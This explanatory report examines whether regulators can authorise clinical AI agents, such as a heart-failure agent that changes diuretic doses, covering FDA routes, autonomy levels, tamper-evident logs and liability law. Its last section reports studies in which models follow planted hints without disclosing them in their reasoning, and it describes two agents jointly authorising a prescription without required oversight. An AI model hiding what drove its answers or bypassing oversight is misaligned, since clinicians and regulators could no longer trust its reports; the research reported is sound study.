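# Can regulators authorise clinical AI whose individual decisions cannot be audited?

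## What is a clinical AI agent, and what does authorising one decide?

A clinical AI agent is an AI system that carries out steps in a patient's care, such as adjusting a dose or placing an order, as well as giving information. Recent agents mostly run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few already renew prescriptions or help people with diabetes manage their medication, and developers are working on agents that would do much more. A regulator has to authorise most such products before they can go on sale. This is difficult because nobody, including the company that trained the model, can fully establish why it produced a particular action rather than another.

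The US government, for example, is paying for AI agents to treat heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly for the body's needs. Its Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, or ARPA-H, runs a programme named ADVOCATE to develop a system that connects to patient records and "writes and modifies prescriptions". A patient might tell such an agent one evening that her ankles are swollen. The agent retrieves her chart, which shows that she has gained two kilos in a week and that her kidney tests are normal. It asks her about breathlessness, then raises the dose of her diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid. The pharmacy receives the new prescription before any doctor has looked at it.

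Nobody has authorised an agent that does all this for heart failure, but ARPA-H has picked three teams (Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc) to build agents that support patients autonomously between visits. Each team must apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 24 months of its contract. ARPA-H justifies the programme as a way to improve access to care, since nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist.

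### From language model to agent

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From everything in its input (instructions, chart, the patient's messages) it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token, appends it to the text and starts again. The usual conversion is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

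where z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over all tokens, and T is a setting called temperature. The scores depend on billions of numbers that training has tuned on a vast body of text. No programmer wrote a rule linking swollen ankles to a higher dose. Developers typically cannot even know everything in the training data, as the agency noted in FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its outside advisers.

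The picking step explains why the same input can give different outputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the crucial word the model assigns 60% to "increase", 30% to "maintain" and 10% to "refer". If the software draws at random from those probabilities, ten runs on an identical chart will give "increase" about six times. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes the probabilities to roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, and near zero the software picks the most likely word almost every time. Some variation remains even then, because tiny rounding differences between runs can change which word ranks first when two are nearly tied. In practice, outputs also vary because patients word things differently and companies update their models.

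Variability and opacity are separate problems. The FDA observed that older medical AI, such as software that outlines a tumour on a scan, generally gives reproducible results, even where nobody can fully explain them. A developer could make a language model always give the same answer to the same input and be no closer to knowing why it favoured "increase".

A model by itself only returns text. It becomes part of an agent when software around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query or a pharmacy order, and feeds the results back to the model. *Agentic AI in Healthcare* (Roberts and Kowalczyk, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes what happened, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task, hands it to someone else or stops. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a short review, describes memory as often helpful but not essential,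 and treats human oversight as a safeguard people add rather than as part of the agent. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, selected 557 studies by what each system did, because authors use the word "agent" so inconsistently.

The loop makes auditing harder because each output becomes part of the next input. If each step in a ten-step task had a 95% chance of going the usual way, independently of the others, all ten would do so in only about 60% of runs. Many departures from the usual path would be harmless, but someone investigating one bad dose would have to reconstruct a chain of steps, any of which might have gone differently.

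### What a device regulator decides

A regulator authorises a product for an intended use, not "AI" or a language model in general. The intended use states the product's purpose, the patients it is for and the setting. For that use, the FDA looks for what it calls reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. In essence, it judges whether the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, said it concentrates on heart failure partly because "you need an intended use for your technology" (BenefitsPRO, *The Trump administration seeks to authorize generative AI in high-risk clinical care*, 2026).

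The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc, a product from one of the ADVOCATE teams, describes software for medication management in adults with type 2 diabetes, a narrower use than the technology might suggest. The foundation model underneath such a product (a large general-purpose model, often from another company) usually has no medical intended use of its own, so the product's manufacturer is responsible for the finished device. But a generative AI system that accepts any question can drift outside its stated purpose, and the FDA has acknowledged that it may struggle to classify a device whose intended use nobody can define.

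The United States sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and has three main routes to market. Under a 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no such predecessor, and it creates a category that later products can cite. Premarket approval, for Class III, is the most demanding route and normally requires the manufacturer's own clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. In the European Union, a manufacturer puts a CE mark on its device to declare that it meets EU law. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent certifier known as a notified body must check that claim first.

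The route affects how much an authorisation establishes. The FDA (2025) found UpDoc substantially equivalent to an older product on December 23, 2025, twelve weeks after receiving the application. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database classes UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. To reach its finding, the FDA compared the two products and only indirectly made a new assessment of benefit against risk. On any of these routes, the regulator judges how a product will perform across its intended patients and does not review the individual doses they will receive.

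### Permissions short of authorisation

Several other decisions can let an agent reach patients, and they are easily confused in news coverage. One is enforcement discretion, in which a regulator chooses not to enforce a requirement for a time. The company may sell its product, but the regulator has not found that it works. How far enforcement discretion covers language models is unsettled. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Covington, a law firm that advises manufacturers, pointed out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper leaves open which functions count as devices and which fall under enforcement discretion.

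State pilots work differently. Utah signs agreements that relax a state rule for one company and one product, initially for up to 12 months. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that taking part is "not an endorsement or approval from the state" and does not change federal jurisdiction over devices. In Utah's refill pilots, the AI may only renew what a physician has already prescribed, and only a licensed physician may change a dose, so the diuretic change would break the rules.

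A hospital makes its own decision about what to buy. It may turn down an authorised product, or buy software that no regulator has reviewed because it falls outside the definition of a device. Either way, the hospital has its own work to do. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists choosing the vendor, validating the tool locally, training users and reporting incidents. Utah may write some of this into law. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), a November draft would make hospitals record, for every AI tool, which version is running, which patients it is used on, who may act on its output and who is told when it fails.

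### How much autonomy, and how much harm

The FDA's discussion paper, which is neither guidance nor policy, offers a way to rank generative AI functions by risk along two axes. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. The first axis is the activity the software performs. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) sets out its four positions with examples. A score for the risk of a future heart attack is non-directive information. A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care is information that directs action. Prescribing a drug or starting a set of orders is action-taking, which covers the last two positions: action under a health professional's supervision and fully autonomous action.

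The second axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, and it can outweigh the first. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice on adjusting basal insulin, the long-acting background dose, ranks high although it is only information, as the consultancy Innolitics notes in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Such advice is just as directive when "talk to your doctor" is added. Software that patients use themselves may also rank higher because they may lack the knowledge to recognise a mistake, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains.

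*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing device risk. The comparison fits severity well but probability less well, because an agent's autonomy indicates how likely people are to catch its errors, not how often it makes them. A fully autonomous agent that was almost never wrong could harm fewer patients than an error-prone one whose supervisors were tired. Covington points out that the FDA has not tied positions on the grid to device Classes I to III or to any particular amount of testing.

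A finer scale of autonomy comes from Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, a viewpoint in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* (JMIR). It has five levels, and a heart-failure agent could operate at any of them:

- A0, informational support: it explains to the patient what a diuretic does.
- A1, advisory decision support: it suggests to the cardiologist that the dose may be too low.
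- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares the new prescription, and the cardiologist approves that prescription before it goes out.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it changes the dose itself, within limits a doctor has set, and nobody approves the individual change.
- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it runs the treatment over time and revises the plan as the patient's condition changes.

Liu and Liu assign a level to each task and action within a particular workflow, not to the whole product, so one agent can be at A0 for one task and A3 for another. The step from A2 to A3, which they call the delegation boundary, matters most for auditing, because a person who knows the case has authorised each particular action up to A2, but nobody has from A3 upwards. According to Nonalgorithmic, Utah's draft draws its main line in much the same place and would let systems that act before a clinician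 has evaluated the specific output run only under a temporary agreement with the state.

The Tuesday dose change is action-taking and fully autonomous on the FDA's first axis. On the second, it probably belongs towards the severe end, near the insulin example, because too little diuretic can leave fluid in the lungs and too much can injure the kidneys or lower the blood pressure. On the JMIR scale, it is A3 if the cardiologist had approved a dose range in advance, and A4 if the agent was rewriting the treatment plan. If the cardiologist had approved the new dose first, it would have been A2, and "supervised" on the FDA's first axis. But "supervised" could equally describe a cardiologist who skims a list of completed changes every Friday, which Liu and Liu would put at A3.

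### What an audit would have to answer

Suppose the patient faints on Thursday and her family asks for an investigation. An action-level audit would examine that one dose change and establish what the system did and why.

An auditor can establish what was done from records of which chart entries the agent retrieved, what the patient typed, which model version was running, and what order went to the pharmacy and when. Engineers know how to keep these records, but somebody has to decide to keep them.

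Investigators would find it harder to establish why the agent changed the dose. The cause may have been the swollen ankles, the weight gain or an out-of-date note elsewhere in the chart. If they asked the agent, it would give a fluent reason, but the model generates that reason one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing guarantees that it matches what produced the dose.

Whether raising the dose was good care is a medical question that cardiologists could consider without knowing how the model works. They would ask whether a competent colleague with the same chart would have done the same. They might well conclude that the change was right and the patient unlucky, since fainting is a known risk of diuretics that doctors routinely accept. But their verdict would cover only one patient. To learn whether the agent prescribes well in general, a regulator needs results from many patients,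 and it could have those results without being able to explain any individual dose.

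## What record of each action can be kept, and what can it prove?

To investigate Thursday's faint, somebody has to work out what information the agent was using on Tuesday evening. The chart is a poor guide by then, because staff add to charts and correct them, and the manufacturer may since have changed the agent's instructions or its model. The software therefore has to save the details at the time. For one action, a complete record would hold:

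- the patient data the agent read, with the values as they stood
- the full prompt, meaning the manufacturer's standing instructions plus the patient's messages
- the exact model version and its settings, such as temperature
- any documents the agent retrieved, such as a dosing protocol, and their versions
- every tool call (a request to other software) and what came back
- the model's output, word for word
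- the approvals, including any limits a doctor set in advance, and who gave them
- the time of each step

Together these items give the action's provenance, its traceable origin. The log duplicates part of the chart, so the hospital has to protect the log as carefully as the chart.

### Making alterations visible

A log is weak evidence if the company under investigation can quietly edit it. Engineers guard against this with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one digit of the text gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash. In a hash-chained log, the software computes each entry's hash from the entry and the hash before it:

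h(n) = H(h(n−1) ‖ e(n))

Here e(n) is the text of entry n, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". The log below covers the Tuesday dose change, assuming the cardiologist had approved a dose range in advance. The details are invented, and the hashes are shortened from the usual 64 characters to four.

| Entry | Time | Content | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19:02:10 | Patient writes that her ankles are swollen | 7c1e |
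| 2 | 19:02:14 | Agent reads chart: weight up 2 kg in a week, kidney tests normal, blood pressure 98/60, furosemide (a diuretic) 40 mg daily | b905 |
| 3 | 19:02:50 | Agent asks about breathlessness; patient answers "no" | 41fa |
| 4 | 19:02:52 | Agent retrieves the clinic's diuretic protocol, version 12 | d630 |
| 5 | 19:02:58 | Model returns "increase furosemide to 80 mg daily" (prompt, model version and settings attached) | e27d |
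| 6 | 19:02:59 | Software confirms that 80 mg is within the cardiologist's approved range of 40 to 80 mg | 0c88 |
| 7 | 19:03:01 | Pharmacy acknowledges the order | 93b6 |

A blood pressure of 98/60 is low, and a bigger dose of diuretic could lower it further. Suppose that after the faint an employee of the manufacturer changes the reading in entry 2 to 128/80. The hash of the altered entry is no longer b905, so anyone who recomputes the chain will find that it breaks there. The employee could recompute every later hash too and produce a consistent forgery, but the last hash would then differ from 93b6. The hospital can expose the forgery if it received 93b6 on Tuesday evening, but a chain that only the manufacturer holds offers much less protection.

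Digital signatures also show who made an entry. The signer uses a secret key to compute a code from the entry, and anyone can check the code with the matching public key. If the pharmacy signs its acknowledgements, the manufacturer cannot forge one.

Neither technique ensures that an entry is accurate. If the software had left the blood pressure out of entry 2 when writing it, the chain would preserve the omission. To find it, an investigator would have to compare the log with records that other organisations keep, such as the hospital's list of what its system sent to the agent.

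### Building the record into the agent

*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework for governing AI agents by three IBM employees, proposes signing every tool call, decision point and significant internal state. The software would store the entries in a ledger that accepts additions but no edits, then assemble them into an "action provenance graph". The graph links each step to the steps it drew on, whereas a hash chain only puts entries in order. An auditor could trace the pharmacy order back to the range check and the model's output, the output to the prompt, and the prompt to the chart readings, the patient's answers and the protocol. The graph would also show which policies were in force and whether a human had approved, modified or denied the action.

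Auditors could use the graph to "reconstruct causal pathways", as the framework claims, but only for the movement of data. If a wrong weight got into the prompt, the graph would show where it came from. For the step inside the model, it would record only that this output followed that prompt. AGENTSAFE is also still a proposal, with a plan for testing on 50 to 100 scenarios and no results yet.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an implemented agent, Decision2Care, that works up emergency patients without writing free text. A decision model reads the case so far and assigns a probability to every option on a list, such as the possible diagnoses or the next tests. A deterministic controller then applies fixed rules. For example, it takes the most probable action, and it orders a laboratory test if the probability that the test is needed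 reaches 0.5. The software saves each question, the case information at that moment, the probabilities and the rule.

One patient had abdominal pain shortly after having their gallbladder removed. From the history alone, the agent gave a probability of 0.89 to an inflamed gallbladder, which was impossible, and 0.05 to a blood clot in the lungs. It raised the probability of a clot to 0.45 after a scan of the abdomen and to 0.96 after a scan of the chest. A reviewer can see each of these estimates in the saved record, including the early mistake.

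Bao and colleagues tested the agent on records of 546 past emergency admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering 12 diseases. The agent requested parts of each record one after another, and the researchers scored its final diagnosis against the one the hospital recorded. For comparison, they ran MIRA-v2, an agent that works in ordinary text, with three language models.

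| | Decision2Care | MIRA-v2, across three models |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 86.5% | 86.1% to 91.7% |
| Median time per case | 2.2 seconds | 92 to 100 seconds |
| Cost of all 546 cases, one run | $1.31 | $20.50 to $79.70 |

Decision2Care, the more auditable design, was about five percentage points less accurate than the strongest comparator. The true gap may be larger, because in 164 cases the history supplied to Decision2Care included some of what happened in the emergency department, and MIRA-v2 had restricted access to that information. Gallbladder inflammation accounted for more than half of the shortfall against the two better models. In heart failure, Decision2Care reached 65% compared with about 80%, but on only 13 admissions.

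The record also covers treatment. For a patient with appendicitis and a listed antibiotic allergy, the agent first chose a combination that included ceftriaxone, which its allergy check flagged. The check also flagged its next choice, cefazolin, and the agent settled on a third combination that passed. Across 355 admissions, an automated evaluator judged that 88.2% of the agent's drug decisions followed guidelines, compared with 81.4% for the hospital's documented first-day care. The comparison covers only patients whom the agent had already diagnosed correctly, so it provides little evidence about the orders that would follow a wrong diagnosis.

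Because the agent is fast, an auditor can delete one item from a saved case, rerun the diagnosis and see whether the answer changes. In the 37 pancreatitis cases with results for two pancreatic enzymes, deleting those results lowered accuracy by 54 points, while deleting any other source made no difference. The agent assigned at least 70% confidence to 269 of its diagnoses, and 265 of them were right. In each of the other four, its confidence had jumped after a single imaging report, and deleting that report corrected the diagnosis in three.

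### Where the record stops

In one case, the agent's diagnosis was still wrong after the ultrasound report was removed. The patient had pancreatitis, but the report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis", an inflamed gallbladder. Nobody had ordered pancreatic enzyme tests, and adding one result afterwards lowered the agent's confidence to 0.62 without changing the diagnosis. Bao and colleagues conclude that the agent took the report's wording as the diagnosis. They may well be right, but the record establishes only that confidence rose when the report arrived. To test whether the phrase was responsible, they would have to change it and leave the rest of the report alone.

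The dose change would be harder still. Swollen ankles and weight gain both suggest excess fluid, so an investigator who deleted either one might find that the model still answered "increase". That wouldn't prove the deleted item had played no part on Tuesday, since each may have been enough on its own. Deletion measures how the output depends on the inputs, which is useful and the closest the record comes to a reason, but it doesn't show how the model weighed them. A reason that the agent wrote into the log at the time wouldn't settle the matter either, because that is generated text too.

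Entries 1 to 7 can establish who did what, when and with which data, and that nobody approved the individual dose. They cannot establish why the model produced "increase" just after receiving a blood pressure of 98/60.

### Replaying an action later

Even the deletion test works only if the investigator can rerun the same model and get comparable answers. Bao and colleagues ran every system five times because neither their decision model nor the language models always gave identical answers to repeated requests. An individual patient's result can therefore depend partly on chance even when average performance is steady. Decision2Care's overall accuracy ranged only from 85.9% to 87.0%, but of the 15 patients with a clot in the lungs, it diagnosed 13 correctly in its worst run and 14 in its best, so at least one patient was diagnosed correctly in one run and wrongly in another.

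One replay therefore proves little, and a different answer doesn't mean somebody falsified the log. An investigator can learn more by running the saved prompt many times. If 60 of 100 runs gave "increase", the model's true rate for that prompt would probably lie between about 50% and 70%, and the Tuesday dose would be a typical output. If no run did, the rate would probably be under 3%, and the investigator should suspect a rare draw, an incomplete log or a changed model. Saving the probabilities at the time, as Decision2Care does, removes some of this guesswork.

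The model that made a decision may also no longer be available. Many manufacturers will rent a foundation model hosted by another company, which may replace the model without changing its name, or alter the filters and hidden instructions around it. A log entry that gives only the product name could then refer to several different systems. Manufacturers can insist on a fixed, dated version and continued access to it after the host retires it, or they can run a model whose files they hold themselves. Running their own model looks practical for some tasks. When Bao and colleagues replaced their hosted decision model with two downloadable ones, accuracy was 85.9% and 87.2%, and both ran on a single desktop machine.

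Several agents acting on one another's output create a different problem. Khan and colleagues' table of risks for a healthcare agent includes a case in which a doctor's agent and a pharmacy's agent together unintentionally authorise a prescription without the required oversight. In the diuretic case, the doctor's agent might tell the pharmacy's agent that the new dose is "within the approved range", and the pharmacy's agent might treat this as a doctor's approval of the order. Each log would accurately record what its own system did, but the pharmacy's would show an approved prescription while the other would show that no doctor had seen it. An investigator would find the mistake only by joining the two logs, which requires a shared identifier for the action, synchronised clocks and two companies willing to hand over their records.

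There is little evidence on how well any of this works in practice. Fan and colleagues reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that researchers evaluated the traceability of evidence less consistently than accuracy and similar scores.

### What the record is worth after a harm

An investigator can often use the log to locate a failure without knowing why the model acted as it did. If the 98/60 reading appears in entry 2, the agent had the information, and the investigator must judge whether a safe product should raise the dose anyway. If the reading was in the chart but not in entry 2, the retrieval software missed it. If a nurse had typed it into another patient's chart, the hospital made the mistake. If the version in entry 5 isn't the one the regulator authorised, the manufacturer has a separate problem.

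These distinctions matter because different parties may have to pay. The American Medical Association has proposed that developers, hospitals and clinicians share responsibility for clinical AI. In the European Union, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, tightens the rules for manufacturers of products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. The new directive counts software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if no one was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

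The supplier of a defective component is also liable, and that could include the company behind the foundation model. A hospital that builds an agent for its own use counts as a manufacturer. National law still governs claims that a doctor or hospital was negligent.

The patient must still prove the defect, her injury and the causal link between them. She would have little chance of doing so without the manufacturer's records, so the European Parliament and Council give her a right to evidence. Once she has presented enough to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets during disclosure and require the manufacturer to present the material in an easily understandable form. According to the explanatory recitals in the text published by the Council of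 the European Union, disclosure can extend to new documents the defendant must compile from what it holds. A judge could therefore ask for a readable reconstruction of Tuesday evening instead of a million lines of raw log.

If the manufacturer fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes this if the patient shows that the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of harm, or that an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

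Another presumption fits opaque systems more closely and shifts some of the burden of their opacity from the patient to the manufacturer. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the patient to prove the defect or the causal link, even after full disclosure, the court must presume whichever of these she can show is likely. The Council of the European Union's text gives machine learning and innovative medical devices as examples of such complexity, and adds that she needn't explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty.

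It doesn't guarantee that she wins. Because a correct dose can also cause fainting, the injury alone may not make a defect likely. Stronger evidence would be replays in which the model rarely raised the dose, or figures showing that the agent's patients faint more often than other patients on the same drug. The manufacturer may rebut any of the presumptions, and a good log can help it do so by showing that the agent read the right values and stayed within the cardiologist's limits. It also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence. It cannot avoid liability by arguing that the defect arrived later in a software update under its own control.

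Under these rules, a court can only order disclosure of evidence that exists, so a company might benefit from keeping no log. The Council of the European Union text partly removes that advantage. Where EU or national law requires a product to be able to log its operation, as the AI Act will for many medical systems, lacking that ability is itself a reason to presume a defect. Manufacturers also have a reason to keep records for years, because a patient normally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is liable. She can sue up to 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear.

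National parliaments have been writing the directive into their own law. *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a German press release, announced in October that the Bundestag had passed its version. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a split in the European Parliament over whether to bring it back.

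### The same claim in an American court

The United States has no federal equivalent of the directive. Product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about when software counts as a product. The patient generally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, although many states let a jury infer a defect from an obvious malfunction. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked most state-law claims over the design of devices that had gone through premarket approval, but its earlier decision in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) left such claims largely open for 510(k) devices such as UpDoc.

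American claimants have strong powers to obtain documents before trial. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2026), patients' families allege that the insurer used the nH Predict algorithm to deny coverage for care. In March a federal magistrate judge granted all or part of their requests in six of seven categories of documents, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The dispute concerns insurance contracts, not an injury from a device, but a patient harmed by a clinical agent could make similar requests.

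The penalty for missing records applies more narrowly in the United States than in Europe. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. The duty to preserve records generally starts when a party can foresee a lawsuit. A company that routinely deleted the Tuesday log before anyone complained might face no penalty, unless another rule required it to keep the log.

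A surviving log must still be admitted as evidence. Federal Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party authenticate a machine's output by describing the process and showing that it produces an accurate result. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, discusses the criticism that this wording confuses whether the evidence is what the party says it is with whether it is reliable. A hash chain is relevant to the first question because it can help persuade a judge that the model returned "increase" at 19:02:58, but it doesn't show whether 80 mg was a sound dose.

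The proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would have held some machine output to the reliability standard for expert witnesses. LexBlog's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) gives the drafting committee's example, an AI diagnostic report offered in a malpractice case to show that a physician missed a diagnosis. The committee decided in May not to advance the proposal, which puts any version of it more than three years away, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

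## Can anyone establish why the system took a particular action?

With a complete log, an investigator knows that the model returned "increase" less than a minute after the agent read a blood pressure of 98/60. To find out why, they could score how much each input contributed, change an input and rerun the model, read the model's written reasoning, or trace the computation inside it. Researchers have tried all four methods on medical questions, but mostly on multiple-choice exams, which are much tidier than a patient's chart.

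Anyone asking why the system took a particular action is looking for a faithful explanation, one that reports the factors that produced the output. A cardiologist can judge whether the system's stated reason is medically sound, but not whether it is faithful.

### Scoring each input

Feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. For a scan, software usually draws the numbers as a heat map over the image. For a patient's chart, it might rank the inputs in a list, with weight gain at the top and blood pressure at the bottom.

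Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the case, collects the model's answers and fits a simple formula to them. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players:

φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

S is the set of inputs that come before input i in a given order, and v(S) is the model's probability of "increase" when it receives only those inputs. So φ(i) is the average amount by which adding input i raises that probability.

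The scores can be correct and still hide what an investigator needs. Take two invented models that receive the ankle swelling, the weight gain, both or neither:

| Findings supplied | Model A: chance of "increase" | Model B: chance of "increase" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 10% |
| Swollen ankles only | 60% | 10% |
| Weight gain only | 60% | 10% |
| Both | 60% | 60% |

For Model A, either finding is enough, so whichever comes first adds 50 points and the other adds nothing. Model B needs both, so the first adds nothing and the second adds 50. Averaged over the two orders, each finding scores 25 in both models. But if the extra two kilos turned out to belong to another patient, Model A would probably have raised the dose anyway, and Model B probably wouldn't have.

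*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader version of this complaint. LIME and SHAP identify the most influential features but not the associations the model has learned, and people who see a list of sensible-looking features may assume the model reasoned as a doctor would.

The scores also have practical problems. Twenty chart entries can be combined in more than a million ways, so the software has to estimate the scores from a sample of those combinations. A heart-failure chart with no blood pressure is also unusual, so the missing entry may itself affect the model's output.

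### Changing an input

A more direct check is to change one thing in the saved prompt and see whether the answer changes, as Bao and colleagues did with Decision2Care. Researchers have also tested explanations this way. If a model's stated reason for an answer is a particular finding, deleting that finding should affect the answer.

A model's explanation of its answer usually doesn't identify what the answer depended on. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Deleting a cited concept changed the answer only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 questions. Each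 step of a model's reasoning had to quote the words in the question that supported it, and the researchers blanked out one quotation at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the answer.

Some of the other 77% or 90% of the models' reasons may still be genuine. One finding may be enough when another is deleted, as with the swollen ankles and the weight gain. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound, because it misses steps that work together.

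Bolla and colleagues also found that cited concepts mattered less when the answer was correct (21%) than when it was wrong (40%). They suspect that models often reach correct answers by a shortcut and add the clinical reasons afterwards. The difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that a model unsure of an answer may change it after any edit, or after none. If a model gives one answer in 60% of runs and another in 40%, two runs on the same question will disagree 48% of the time. The study's data fit this explanation, since concepts appeared to matter most for questions on which the models were least consistent.

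One of the study's worked examples adds to the doubt. A model diagnosed a newborn with DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and the researchers counted "DiGeorge syndrome" among the concepts that actually drove the answer. But that was the model's own diagnosis and doesn't appear in the printed case, so it is unclear what they deleted from the question. Running the unedited question repeatedly would have shown how much of the change in the answer was due to chance.

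In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed details in medical questions instead of deleting them. They swapped "acute" for "chronic", reversed a negation or altered the patient's age or sex, then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the new detail and whether its answer changed. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, an average of 72.9% of cases showed no mention of the new detail and no change in the answer. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about preventing mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still wrote about the acute kind and gave the same drug.

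An unchanged answer is often the right one. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and judged that the original answer remained defensible in 98.5% of them. It may also be reasonable for a model to ignore an age that is irrelevant to the question. The mountain sickness case is more worrying, because the reasoning addressed a different question from the one asked. Xu and colleagues also found that corrupting the written reasoning left accuracy unchanged and that models did just as well when told to answer directly. Most of these models are small by current standards, and exam questions may be easy enough for them to answer without any working, as could a question about a routine diuretic dose.

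### Reading the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, separately from and before the response that the user reads. The trace is better evidence than a reason the agent gives after a dose change, because the model produced it before the change and used it as input for the words that followed. But the trace can omit something that affected the answer.

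To measure how often a model's stated reasoning omits what caused its answer, researchers need to know the cause, so they plant one themselves. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a team at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, added hints to questions, such as a suggested answer or a clue in the metadata, and checked whether models that used a hint acknowledged it in their reasoning. The rate of acknowledgement was often below 20%, according to *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026).

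*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard questions too, without artificially planted hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two logically contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length did better, though not perfectly.

Whether a model discloses what influenced it also depends on the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A manufacturer that tested its agent only with obviously bad instructions could become far too confident in the agent's reasoning.

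Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to medical questions where B was wrong. ChatGPT chose the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Claude mentioned the hint in its explanations in about half of these cases, while ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did.

Patients cannot easily tell when an explanation is bad. In another part of the study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated the three models' replies to 30 questions that people had posted online. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well.

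Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the largest of these medical experiments and compared the trace with the response. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 questions, either fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or a bare assertion that the option was correct. They tested a small open model (R1-14B), a large open one (gpt-oss-120b) and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They measured disclosure on a subset of 1,153 questions.

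| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response didn't mention the evidence | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response didn't mention the assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

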